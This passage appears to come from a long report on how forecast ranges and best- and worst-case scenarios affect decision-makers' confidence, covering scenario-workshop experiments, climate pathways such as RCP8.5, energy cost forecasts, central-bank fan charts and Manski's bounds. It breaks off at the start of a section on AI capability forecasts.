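Suppose an official expects a school program to raise attendance by 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study finds an increase of 2 points. If the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4, its standard error is about 1. The weight on the study's finding, w, is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and she should now expect an increase of 2.4 points. If the interval runs from −6 to 10, the standard error is about 4, w is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, and she should still expect an increase of about 4.6 points. An official who ignored the intervals would expect the same increase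 after either study.

A minister who ignores the width of a forecast's range would adjust his expectations just as far towards a predicted battery price of $60 whether the bounds were $35 and $110 or $55 and $65. Showing him the bounds would be honest but would have little effect on his expectations.

Other experiments suggest that officials do care about precision when they can recognize it, as with sample size. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and valued studies with larger samples more. Nakajima (2021) found that officials in American state and local education agencies also preferred larger studies but had no preference between experiments and observational studies.

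A larger sample normally gives a narrower confidence interval, so these preferences seem to conflict with Vivalt and Coville's result. One explanation is that anyone can see that 5,000 pupils are more than 200, while reading an interval takes some training. The tasks also differed, because people can choose which study to read just by ranking the options, but to revise a belief they must work out how much to change it. An official could rank two studies correctly and then give both the same weight. An adviser might therefore do better to explain the basis for her bounds, such as the size of the errors in earlier battery forecasts, although none of these experiments tested that.

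### Probabilities for readers and forecasters

Most pairs of best-case and worst-case scenarios omit numerical probabilities. National security analysts often avoid them too, partly because critics worry that precise numbers could bias both analysts and decision-makers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments that tested this concern with national security professionals.

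Decision-makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to critics' fears that numbers would give them false assurance. But Friedman and colleagues found that when respondents had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified overconfidence, particularly among those who were worst at the task.

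The same numerical format can thus make the reader more careful and the forecaster more overconfident. If the minister learns that the price has a 10% chance of exceeding $85, he may ask for more evidence before he commits to the storage scheme. The adviser who has to supply the 10% may make an error that a vague phrase would have hidden. The effect on forecasters agrees with Hu and Simmons, whose participants became surer of their own predictions after assigning probabilities to every outcome. Neither result shows that forecasters would have been well calibrated if they had used words, since it is hard to check whether "likely" was right.

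*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examined how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This takes much less time than a day of scenario planning, but better test scores don't guarantee better judgment in a real crisis. As Friedman points out, many national security outcomes have no clear line between success and failure, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official was too optimistic.

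These experiments compared numbers with words, or people who had training with people who didn't. They suggest that adding probabilities to a best and a worst case would make readers more cautious, but they don't show what happens when an official sees such a pair.

### A day of scenarios and an unchanged average

Phadnis and colleagues came closest to testing scenarios in a real decision. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies that had to decide which roads, railways, ports and other infrastructure to invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies handpicked the participants, including trucking company owners, transport executives and government planners, and told them their evaluations would inform the agencies' plans.

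The project had four scenarios, and each workshop used three or four of them. They were alternative futures rather than best and worst cases, so a port could do well in one and badly in another without either being good or bad overall.

Each expert first filled in a questionnaire that asked whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice. They then received a brochure describing one of the scenarios. At the workshop, experts with the same scenario formed a group, watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region and voted with poker chips. Each expert had 100 points to divide among the investments and one to three vetoes for those that would be wasteful in that future. The experts then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their votes to each other and discussed which investments did well across the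 scenarios, and the experts answered the questionnaire a third time.

At a state transport department, the researchers compared 343 of the experts' judgments before and after the workshop. The experts had changed their advice, their confidence or both in 55% of them. At an ocean port, where the questionnaire had a finer confidence scale, 69% of 285 judgments changed. But average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 before the workshop to 0.814 afterwards, and the state department's experts showed no significant overall change either.

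The distribution at the port shows how much movement the average conceals.

| Confidence in the advice | Judgments before | Judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 51 |
| 90–100% | 63 | 52 |
| 80–90% | 45 | 71 |
| 70–80% | 46 | 40 |
| 60–70% | 46 | 31 |
| 50–60% | 14 | 22 |
| 50% | 20 | 18 |

Many judgments ended up in the 80–90% band, while the bands just above and below it shrank. More judgments may have changed than the table shows, because the 51 judgments at 100% afterwards need not be the same 51 as before.

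Average confidence can stay the same even when individual planners' views change. Suppose two planners are each 80% sure that a port should build a new terminal. If one is 95% sure after a workshop and the other 65%, the average is still 80%. A planner could also go from 85% sure that the port should build the terminal to 85% sure that it shouldn't. Her support for the terminal would have fallen from 85% to 15%, but researchers who measured only her confidence would not detect the change.

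At the state department, experts favoured an investment in 80% of the judgments at the start of the workshop and 73% at the end. The workshop may have made them a little more sceptical of spending, though they were about as sure of their advice as before.

Phadnis and colleagues found that after experts had studied only one scenario, their judgments of investments tended to move with the future it described. At the port, 288 of 404 judgments changed at this stage, and 47% of the changes made the expert more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% for investments that the expert's group had voted useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had voted wasteful. This supports the researchers' view that the scenario's story mattered.

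The support is weaker than it looks, because the votes came from the same experts who then answered the questionnaire. Someone who had turned against a rail line for an unrelated reason, such as a colleague's remark about its cost, would vote against it and also rate it lower in the questionnaire. In a stricter test, outsiders would judge which investments suit each scenario.

Experts who were most certain at the start changed their judgments least often. At the port, only 37% of the judgments that began at complete certainty changed after one scenario, compared with about 76% of the rest. The state department's results were similar. Experts may have dismissed scenarios that contradicted a firm belief. If so, scenarios would do least to correct the most overconfident people. But part of the difference comes from the scale, because an expert who is already certain can only become less confident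 or reverse her advice, while one who is 75% sure can also become more confident.

The workshops had no control group of experts who answered twice without seeing the scenarios, because the agencies wanted every expert to take part in the planning. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 55% or 69% was due to the scenarios. People who answer the same long questionnaire twice within a few days give somewhat different answers anyway, and a scale with more levels records more of these small differences. That may be why more judgments changed at the port than at the state department.

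The finding that average confidence held steady has the same weakness. The scenarios could have lowered confidence while a day of discussion with respected colleagues raised it by the same amount. A control group that discussed the investments without scenarios would separate the two effects. The study is good evidence that experts can leave a scenario workshop about as confident as they arrived, but only weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect.

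The result differs from both earlier student experiments, in which confidence ratings rose and ranges widened. The experts also rated their confidence in advice, such as "build the terminal", rather than in a forecast, such as the number of containers in 2040. Such advice can be good in most futures. Nobody asked the experts for a range, so their uncertainty could have grown without showing in the results.

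### Flexible and robust choices

The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, measured participants' choices instead of their confidence. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts recommended one of four investment strategies. The least flexible strategy committed money to specific projects. The most flexible one set money aside for a type of infrastructure, such as border crossings, and left the choice of projects for later. A **flexible option** in this sense lets a decision-maker adapt as events unfold, whereas a robust option should not need changing.

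| Strategy | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The move from strategy 1 to strategy 3 is large, and Phadnis and colleagues report it as highly significant. However, they tested the 351 recommendations as if they were independent, but 27 people made 13 each. A few experts who switched to strategy 3 in all 13 of their recommendations could have produced much of the change. The day's program may also have steered people toward strategy 3, since the organizers led a discussion of which investments worked across scenarios and the questionnaire noted how flexible each strategy was.

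Half of the recommendations still favoured the least flexible strategy. The researchers suggest that American infrastructure was in such poor condition that experts may have wanted to start building no matter which future came about. That would be reasonable, since keeping options open has drawbacks when the need is urgent.

The fishery experiment compared people given scenarios with people given a forecast, and the scenario group chose robust strategies more often. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* attributes the difference largely to that group's greater attention to worst-case futures. The paper describes the people in the study only as participants, so the finding is better evidence about decision tools than about working fishery managers.

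A person can switch to a robust option without becoming any less sure of the forecast. Suppose the minister can choose a large or a small battery storage scheme, with these invented gains and losses in millions of dollars:

| | Packs at $35 | Packs at $60 | Packs at $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scheme | +100 | +30 | −60 |
| Small scheme | +40 | +20 | −5 |

If a minister gives the three prices chances of 10%, 80% and 10%, the large scheme has an expected gain of $28 million and the small one $19.5 million. If he goes by expected gain, he will build the large scheme. After reading a vivid worst case, he might choose the small one, which is robust because it never does badly.

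One explanation is that he now thinks the worst case is more likely. If the chance of the best case is still 10%, the small scheme has the higher expected gain once the chance of the worst case exceeds about 23%. Another is that his beliefs haven't changed, but he has decided he can't afford to lose $60 million. The fishery result, which suggests attention to bad futures, is compatible with both explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask people for probabilities as well as a choice.

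A robust choice is not always a better one, either. If the chance of the worst case is 10% and the government can absorb the loss, the minister gives up an expected $8.5 million by choosing the small scheme. Whether that is a fair price for insurance against the worst case depends on probabilities that the two scenarios leave out.

### Do people decide better?

Scenarios could improve how people reach a decision even without changing their confidence. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, looked for such an effect in engineers choosing between early technology concepts. They tested 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students.

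Everyone had ten minutes to read financial and carbon figures for two product concepts and choose one. They then rated their own decision-making on 16 statements, such as whether they had considered uncertainty and understood the context. Next, they chose between two new concepts. This time, 28 people also saw how each concept would perform in two future scenarios, while the other 19 again had only the basic report.

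The scenario group improved more, or declined less, than the control group on six of the seven practices the researchers scored, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for considering uncertainty, where the scenario group's rating rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the control group's fell by 0.32. With so few people and such varied answers, the gap of 0.46 would have had to be about 0.7 to be significant.

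Parolin and colleagues put more weight on the statement about understanding the context, for which they report a p-value of 0.063, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Recalculating the test from their published averages and spreads gives about 0.10. With 16 statements, chance alone would produce one or two results at that level. The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect of scenarios, but their claim that it is the first to demonstrate scenarios' potential empirically is too strong.

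People given scenarios reported considering alternative options slightly less than the control group did, perhaps because they had more to read in the same ten minutes. Some also said that the decision had become less clear and relied more on assumptions. If that feeling is common, scenarios could lower people's confidence by making the decision harder rather than by teaching them how uncertain the future is.

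Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) studied four companies, also without random assignment. Parolin and colleagues report that people in this study who took part in scenario planning became less spontaneous, more intuitive and more dependent on others in their decisions. These are changes in decision-making style, and it isn't obvious which are improvements.

Scenario planning reduced **framing bias** in students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found, according to Phadnis and colleagues. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. A minister with this bias might approve a storage scheme when told it has a 73% chance of making money, but reject the same scheme when told it has a 27% chance of losing money. A best and a worst case might also reduce the bias, because they show the gain and the loss side by side, but this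 is an extrapolation from the full planning method.

The students in that experiment also rated the quality of their decisions higher, but such ratings measure confidence more than quality. The students who forecast phone demand thought well of scenarios that had made their forecasts worse.

Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits, but note that stronger firms may be more likely to use it. They also point out that the experts in their own study spent one day with the scenarios and didn't have to answer for their recommendations. Managers at a company like Shell return to scenarios year after year, and Phadnis and colleagues call for a long-term study of whether this changes their judgment in a way that one workshop does not.

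## Published scenarios in climate, energy and monetary policy

Forecasters who publish a best case and a worst case can't explain what they are for the way a workshop organizer can, because strangers use the figures for years and often know little about how they were produced. Climate scientists, energy analysts and central bankers have published ranges and scenarios for decades, long enough to compare many of them with what happened. Hardly anyone measured readers' confidence, so most of the evidence on it is indirect and comes from how readers described the scenarios and what they used them for.

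### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The scenarios came from six computer models with widely varying assumptions (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004: *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*). The IPCC argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

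The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He and other advocates of probabilities also warned that if experts didn't supply them, decision-makers would make up their own, probably to suit their politics. The minister's two officials innocently assigned their own probabilities when one read the battery prices as an 80% range and the other as a 98% range, but an official with a policy to defend could do so on purpose.

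Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped develop the IPCC scenarios, replied within weeks in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and their co-authors make a fuller case in the 2004 essay. In the usual method, which they call "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and analysts then rank policies by expected benefit. This works well for a contained problem, but they argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts' probabilities may then describe the world poorly, and decision-makers will tend to believe whichever ones fit their values. The co-authors also worry about "misplaced concreteness", which is treating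 a probability distribution as a fact about the future when it only summarizes somebody's assumptions.

In their alternative, analysts start with a proposed policy and test it against thousands of possible futures. They separate the futures where it does well from those where it does badly, and look for what the bad ones have in common. They use probabilities only at the end, to work out how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

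This could help the minister choose between the battery schemes. In the earlier example, the small scheme became the better bet once the chance of the worst case exceeded about 23%. He only needs the adviser to tell him whether the chance is above or below that figure, and people who disagree about the exact chance, such as whether it is 8% or 12%, may still agree about that.

This is a good answer to Schneider when an analyst is working for one minister on one decision. But Lempert and colleagues concede that the calculation depends on the analyst's choice of models and policies. Most people who use a published scenario never get such an analysis and work from one they pick from a table.

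### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

In 2011 climate researchers had four new "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) to choose from. Each pathway's name gave the extra energy that the atmosphere would be trapping in 2100, so RCP8.5, the highest, stood for 8.5 watts per square metre. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century.

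RCP8.5 assumed that the world would have no climate policy and would burn about five times as much coal by 2100. It ranked at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that the modellers never designed their scenarios to be equally likely, so this ranking doesn't mean that the world had a 10% chance of doing worse. If one team had published five more versions of a coal-heavy future, RCP8.5 would have dropped to a lower percentile without becoming any more probable.

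Many researchers and journalists nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The small choice of pathways probably contributed too. Of the four, the two middle ones were stabilization scenarios and the lowest had even lower emissions, so someone who wanted to study a world without climate policy would naturally choose RCP8.5. The set did not show that other no-policy scenarios had much lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5.

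RCP8.5 was also easier to believe at the time. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck*, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. The students in the phone experiment seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest movement on their chart, and climate researchers may similarly have believed RCP8.5 because it matched a decade of rising coal use.

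By 2020 the coal boom had stalled. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They proposed using more realistic baselines and assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

### What the defenders answered

The main defence of RCP8.5 came from Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They added up the world's carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and found that the total was within 1% of RCP8.5's. They also said the pathway was the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies. When Hausfather and Peters objected, Schwalm and colleagues published a reply whose title calls the pathway "neither problematic nor misleading".

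Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure because they largely determine how much the world warms, but fifteen years is too short a period to distinguish pathways well. If two pathways start at the same level in 2005 and emissions grow by 1% a year in one and 2% in the other, their cumulative totals differ by only about 8% by 2020. By 2100, annual emissions are two and a half times as high in the second. Close agreement with the early part of a pathway is therefore weak evidence for the rest of it. The result is also different for the pathways that replaced the RCPs, where two middle ones match recent cumulative emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

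Other defenders cared less about whether RCP8.5 was likely. Researchers use high-emission scenarios to find risks that appear only when the planet gets very warm, and warming could release carbon dioxide and methane that nobody has counted as emissions. Someone planning sea walls has reason to study such a future even if it is improbable. In *BAU wow wow*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy for people to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think this would change anything very substantive.

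He is right about the physics, because a climate model gives the same output whatever its input is called. But the name matters a good deal to readers, because "business as usual" is a claim about probability, and the only one many of them saw. Schneider had predicted that users would supply their own probabilities, and many did with RCP8.5, although they were mostly scientists and journalists rather than politicians.

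The second proposal, to attach probabilities, met a different objection. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios and that the IPCC should say so. But they opposed using a single set of best-estimate probabilities because they thought it could give decision-makers "a false sense of certainty". They gave the example of flood defences, which take years to plan and can last more than fifty years. A city that builds for the likely range of sea levels may face a costly rebuild if the sea rises faster. They recommended that the city take the steps it needs now, keep other options open, and decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a change of plan.

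Neither side tested this claim about confidence. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since the national security professionals whom Friedman and colleagues studied became more cautious when they received numerical probabilities. But they were judging short-term actions, and the experiment gave them no reason to suspect that the numbers were wrong, whereas Lawrence and colleagues worry about numbers that are precise but wrong.

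### A worst case on trial as a forecast

Global emissions have so far stayed within the range of the four pathways. They roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, when their growth slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

Participants in laboratory studies judged wide ranges favourably when they contained the outcome, but politicians have been harsher about RCP8.5. On 16 May 2026, after researchers published a new scenario set without it, President Trump announced on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain that the committee, the IPCC, made no such admission and doesn't develop the scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, who has helped design them for many years, told them that RCP8.5 had always been a low-probability, high-risk scenario.

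The attack made some sense to an audience that had heard of RCP8.5 as the expected future. They would see it as a failed forecast if it didn't happen, though a worst case doesn't have to happen to be valid. Many newspaper readers had seen only the top of the climate range, so they had a single number to compare with events. An advocate who quotes only the worst case, hoping to make people take the danger seriously, may damage the forecaster's credibility.

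The same misreading can make climate policy look better than it is. Warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower in the new scenario based on current policies than in RCP8.5, and someone who thought the world had been heading for RCP8.5 would credit the whole difference to clean energy and climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the new scenario with the average of the no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, and find an improvement of around 0.7°C. On their estimate, well over half of the apparent progress comes from starting with an extreme case, though they caution that nobody can know where the world would have ended up.

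### The newest set

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present seven new scenarios, including High, Medium and Very Low, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. None describes a world that never had a climate policy. High assumes that governments roll back their current policies, and Medium assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. The researchers judge emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly.

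Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | IPCC assessments | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Next assessment | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

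The bottom of the range has moved too. Some of the old low scenarios had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which didn't happen. The new Very Low scenario overshoots 1.5°C by more than they did before falling to about 1.6°C in 2100. Events have thus ruled out parts of the old range at both ends, as one would hope if the range was wide enough to begin with.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They mention recent attempts to calculate them, but say these depend on judgments that much of the field doesn't share. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, one such attempt, agrees that there is no consensus on the distribution, but adds that poorly calibrated emissions projections lead to poor decisions about risk.

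The researchers still give some information about probability. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", and they design High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be as low as plausible. They expect both to be less likely than the scenarios in between. Readers therefore learn which scenarios are considered less likely but not how likely each one is, which is still more than readers were told in 2000. They also learn that the judgment of plausibility is subjective, that it ignores any effect of climate change on the economy, and that the real future could fall outside the range.

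Medium is probably the scenario that readers will misread next. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against considering it the most likely scenario, but it is in the middle, has a reassuring name, and describes governments' current policies. Schnaars and Topol suspected decades ago that readers would treat a middle case as the real forecast, and they may still do so despite a warning in a technical paper.

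The seven scenarios' median warming in 2100 ranges from 1.6°C to 3.3°C. That range reflects only differences in emissions, and the climate could respond more or less strongly than the median to the same emissions. In Hausfather's calculations, the 5–95% range for the Medium scenario alone is 2.2–3.9°C. If the logarithm of warming follows a normal curve, Medium has roughly a one-in-four chance of exceeding 3.3°C, and High, whose median is 3.3°C, has an even chance. Someone who remembers only "1.6 to 3.3" will probably mistake those figures for the best and worst cases for warming.

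### Energy costs that fell out of the range

Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*, had already criticized the IPCC's approach on different grounds. They wrote that long-range energy projections had been systematically overconfident and that detailed storylines were likely to make this worse. Building on the conjunction effect, they argued that a detailed story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result, or of results that no story mentions. As a result, a reader given four detailed storylines comes to feel that the future must be one of them.

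Support theory suggests that vivid extremes would widen a reader's range of estimates, whereas Morgan and Keith expect storylines to narrow it. Both could be right, depending on where the reader started. A minister who had only considered a price of $60 may widen his range after reading about battery packs at $35 and $110. An analyst who had considered $20 possible may stop considering it, because the best case is $35 and comes with a convincing story. Morgan and Keith would prefer analysts to start with the quantity, look for as many ways as possible that it could turn out very high or very low, and then assign probabilities to ranges of values.

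Technology costs are a good test of overprecision because experts have given ranges with probabilities, and enough time has passed to check them. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares the observed 2019 costs of six energy technologies with the ranges given by experts and by simple statistical models.

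Some of the models extrapolate the fall in cost over time. Others use **Wright's law**, under which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (production / starting production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its starting level. The models base the width of their forecast range on how irregular past progress has been, so the range can be wide even if nobody feels uncertain.

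The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'. Overprecision thus seems to affect even specialists answering questions about their own field.

Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so costs tended to be lower than forecast. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the energy sector, caused by government policies and by social and market forces, that no one could have foreseen from past data.

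Solar power is the extreme case of costs falling faster than forecast. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the actual rate was about 15%. Over ten years, 2.6% a year takes 23% off the cost, 6% takes off 46% and 15% takes off 80%. Under the most optimistic projection, a solar system would therefore have cost about 2.7 times as much in 2020 as it did.

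Wind followed a similar but less dramatic pattern. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs by 2050* that experts surveyed in 2015 expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did over the next five years. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones.

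A table of best and worst cases drawn from those solar projections would have looked thorough, but its readers would have prepared for a worst case that was nowhere near happening and thought the best case was the most they could hope for. Widening the range in both directions would have been a poor fix, because the centre was wrong too. Cheap renewables are also one reason the successor to RCP8.5 now looks implausible, and modellers who expected solar costs to fall by 2.6% a year had less reason to doubt a future that relied heavily on coal.

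The record doesn't prove Morgan and Keith's explanation. The experts in Meng's comparison gave probability ranges without storylines, and their ranges were still too narrow. Detailed storylines may make overprecision worse, but removing them would not eliminate it.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks forecast only two or three years ahead and receive new data every month, so they can check their forecasts more often than energy analysts can. The Bank of England has published fan charts of inflation since 1996. The darkest band, in the middle, should contain the outcome 30% of the time, and the whole fan should contain it 90% of the time. The charts give readers probabilities, which most pairs of best-case and worst-case scenarios lack.

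The Bank of England underestimated the surge in inflation despite using a fan chart. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. Inflation reached 11.1% that October, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised energy prices. Other central banks also missed the surge, but the Bank nevertheless asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

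In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke recommended getting rid of the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. Part of the difficulty is that the central forecast assumes interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, which the committee that sets rates may not intend to follow. The fan then shows the spread around a forecast that the committee's members might not believe.

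Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios beside it. A scenario can show what would happen if one of the Bank's assumptions were wrong, for example if workers came to expect high inflation and asked for bigger pay rises, and how the Monetary Policy Committee would respond. Businesses and mortgage holders could then work out what the Bank would do in a situation it didn't expect. They can't learn this from a fan chart, which sets bounds on inflation.

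The Bank has moved in this direction. Its May 2025 report included two scenarios alongside the main forecast, one in which worried households and firms spent less and inflation fell faster, and another in which inflation was more persistent. In November 2025 the Bank began publishing a short statement by each committee member, which lets outsiders see how far the members disagree.

The change makes the Bank's forecasts harder to check. After enough quarters, anyone can count how often inflation fell inside a fan chart's 90% band and see whether the fans are too narrow, but two scenarios without probabilities cannot be tested this way. Readers may also treat one scenario above the main forecast and one below it as the limits of what could happen, although the Bank chose them to illustrate particular risks. Bernanke is probably right that few people studied the fans, but those who did were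 best placed to hold the Bank to account.

In *Should Central Banks Communicate Uncertainty in Their Projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2021) ran a laboratory economy in which participants forecast inflation and their forecasts helped to determine it. Some participants saw a central bank's projection as a single number, and others also saw a band showing the uncertainty around it. Those who saw the band made larger errors, were less sure of their own forecasts and found the bank's projections less credible than those who saw only the number.

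This contrasts with the sea-level experiment, where bounds on both sides raised trust, and the setting may explain the difference. In Rholes and Petersen's economy, when everyone expects 2%, their expectations help to bring about 2%. A range gives them no single number to agree on. Participants who forecast alone, and so had no reason to guess what others would do, found the projections much less credible. Sea level does not depend on public expectations, and battery prices depend on them only a little. The case for a single number is therefore stronger in monetary policy than in technology forecasting. Rholes and Petersen's experiment did not include scenarios, so it provides little evidence about Bernanke's replacement for the fan charts.

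Uncertainty can also reduce household spending. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (2024), Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues told some European households the average professional forecast of economic growth and told others the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. Households that became more uncertain about the economy as a result spent less in the following months. A central bank that publishes frightening scenarios in a weak economy might therefore weaken it further, though nobody has shown this.

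### Manski's case for bounds

The economist Charles Manski thinks governments should publish bounds even when a single number would be more convenient. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he complains that official analysts reach exact predictions by making assumptions they can't defend. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that the health care reform then under debate would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The headline estimate came with no range, even though the law would change how millions of patients, employers and insurers behaved.

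Manski starts with what the data can show on their own, then adds assumptions one at a time. Suppose 80% of the companies in a survey respond, and 60% of those say they will buy electric vans. The share of all surveyed companies that plan to buy them is then between 48% (0.8 × 60%), if none of the nonrespondents do, and 68%, if all of them do. An analyst who reports 60% has assumed that nonrespondents are just like respondents. That may be true, but the survey data can't confirm it. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

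Unlike with most best and worst cases, a reader can see where these bounds come from. Apart from sampling error, the share of buyers must be between 48% and 68%. A battery adviser who calls $110 the worst case cannot guarantee that the price won't exceed it, and can at most explain which assumptions would lead to a higher price.

Officials object that they need one number, because a budget has to add up and a vote is yes or no. Manski repeats a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who is supposed to have told an economist that ranges were for cattle. A more serious objection is that politicians can't cope with uncertainty, or will choose whichever end of the range suits them.

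Manski replies that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason to expect less of members of Congress. The experiments in earlier sections only partly support him. Readers of the British unemployment figures coped well with a range, but Kreye's cost engineers mostly turned a range back into a single figure. Still, politicians can choose a convenient number even when the range is hidden, by looking for an analyst who has one.

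His other answer is that people can make a definite choice without a definite forecast. One method is **minimax regret**, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. The minister's two battery schemes give the following regrets, in millions of dollars. The last row assumes that the minister can split the money evenly between them.

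| | Packs at $35 | Packs at $60 | Packs at $110 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scheme | 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Small scheme | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Half of each | 30 | 5 | 27.5 | 30 |

Splitting the money is best by this rule, and Manski often recommends diversifying this way when officials don't know which policy will work. The minister gets a figure for his budget without anyone having to claim to know the price of batteries in 2035.

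The minister does have to trust the bounds. If he can't split the money, minimax regret narrowly favors the large scheme, whose largest regret is $55 million, compared with $60 million for the small one. If the adviser had chosen a more extreme worst case, in which the large scheme lost $80 million and the small one $10 million, the large scheme's largest regret would rise to $70 million and the rule would favor the small scheme. Minimax regret does not account for how likely each case is, so an adviser who makes her worst case more extreme to protect her reputation could change the minister's decision without giving him any new information about batteries.

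## Scenarios in projections of AI capability and risk

An adviser on batteries can base her bounds on decades of price data, but forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have only a few years of comparable measurements, and some of the things they forecast have no agreed definition. They publish point forecasts, intervals, sets of scenarios and detailed stories. A reader who confuses these can mistake a measurement error for a possible future, or an illustration for a prediction.

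### A year with conditions attached

Many forecasts concern **artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, loosely a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median AI expert expected AGI in 2050. The median for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting, was 2047.

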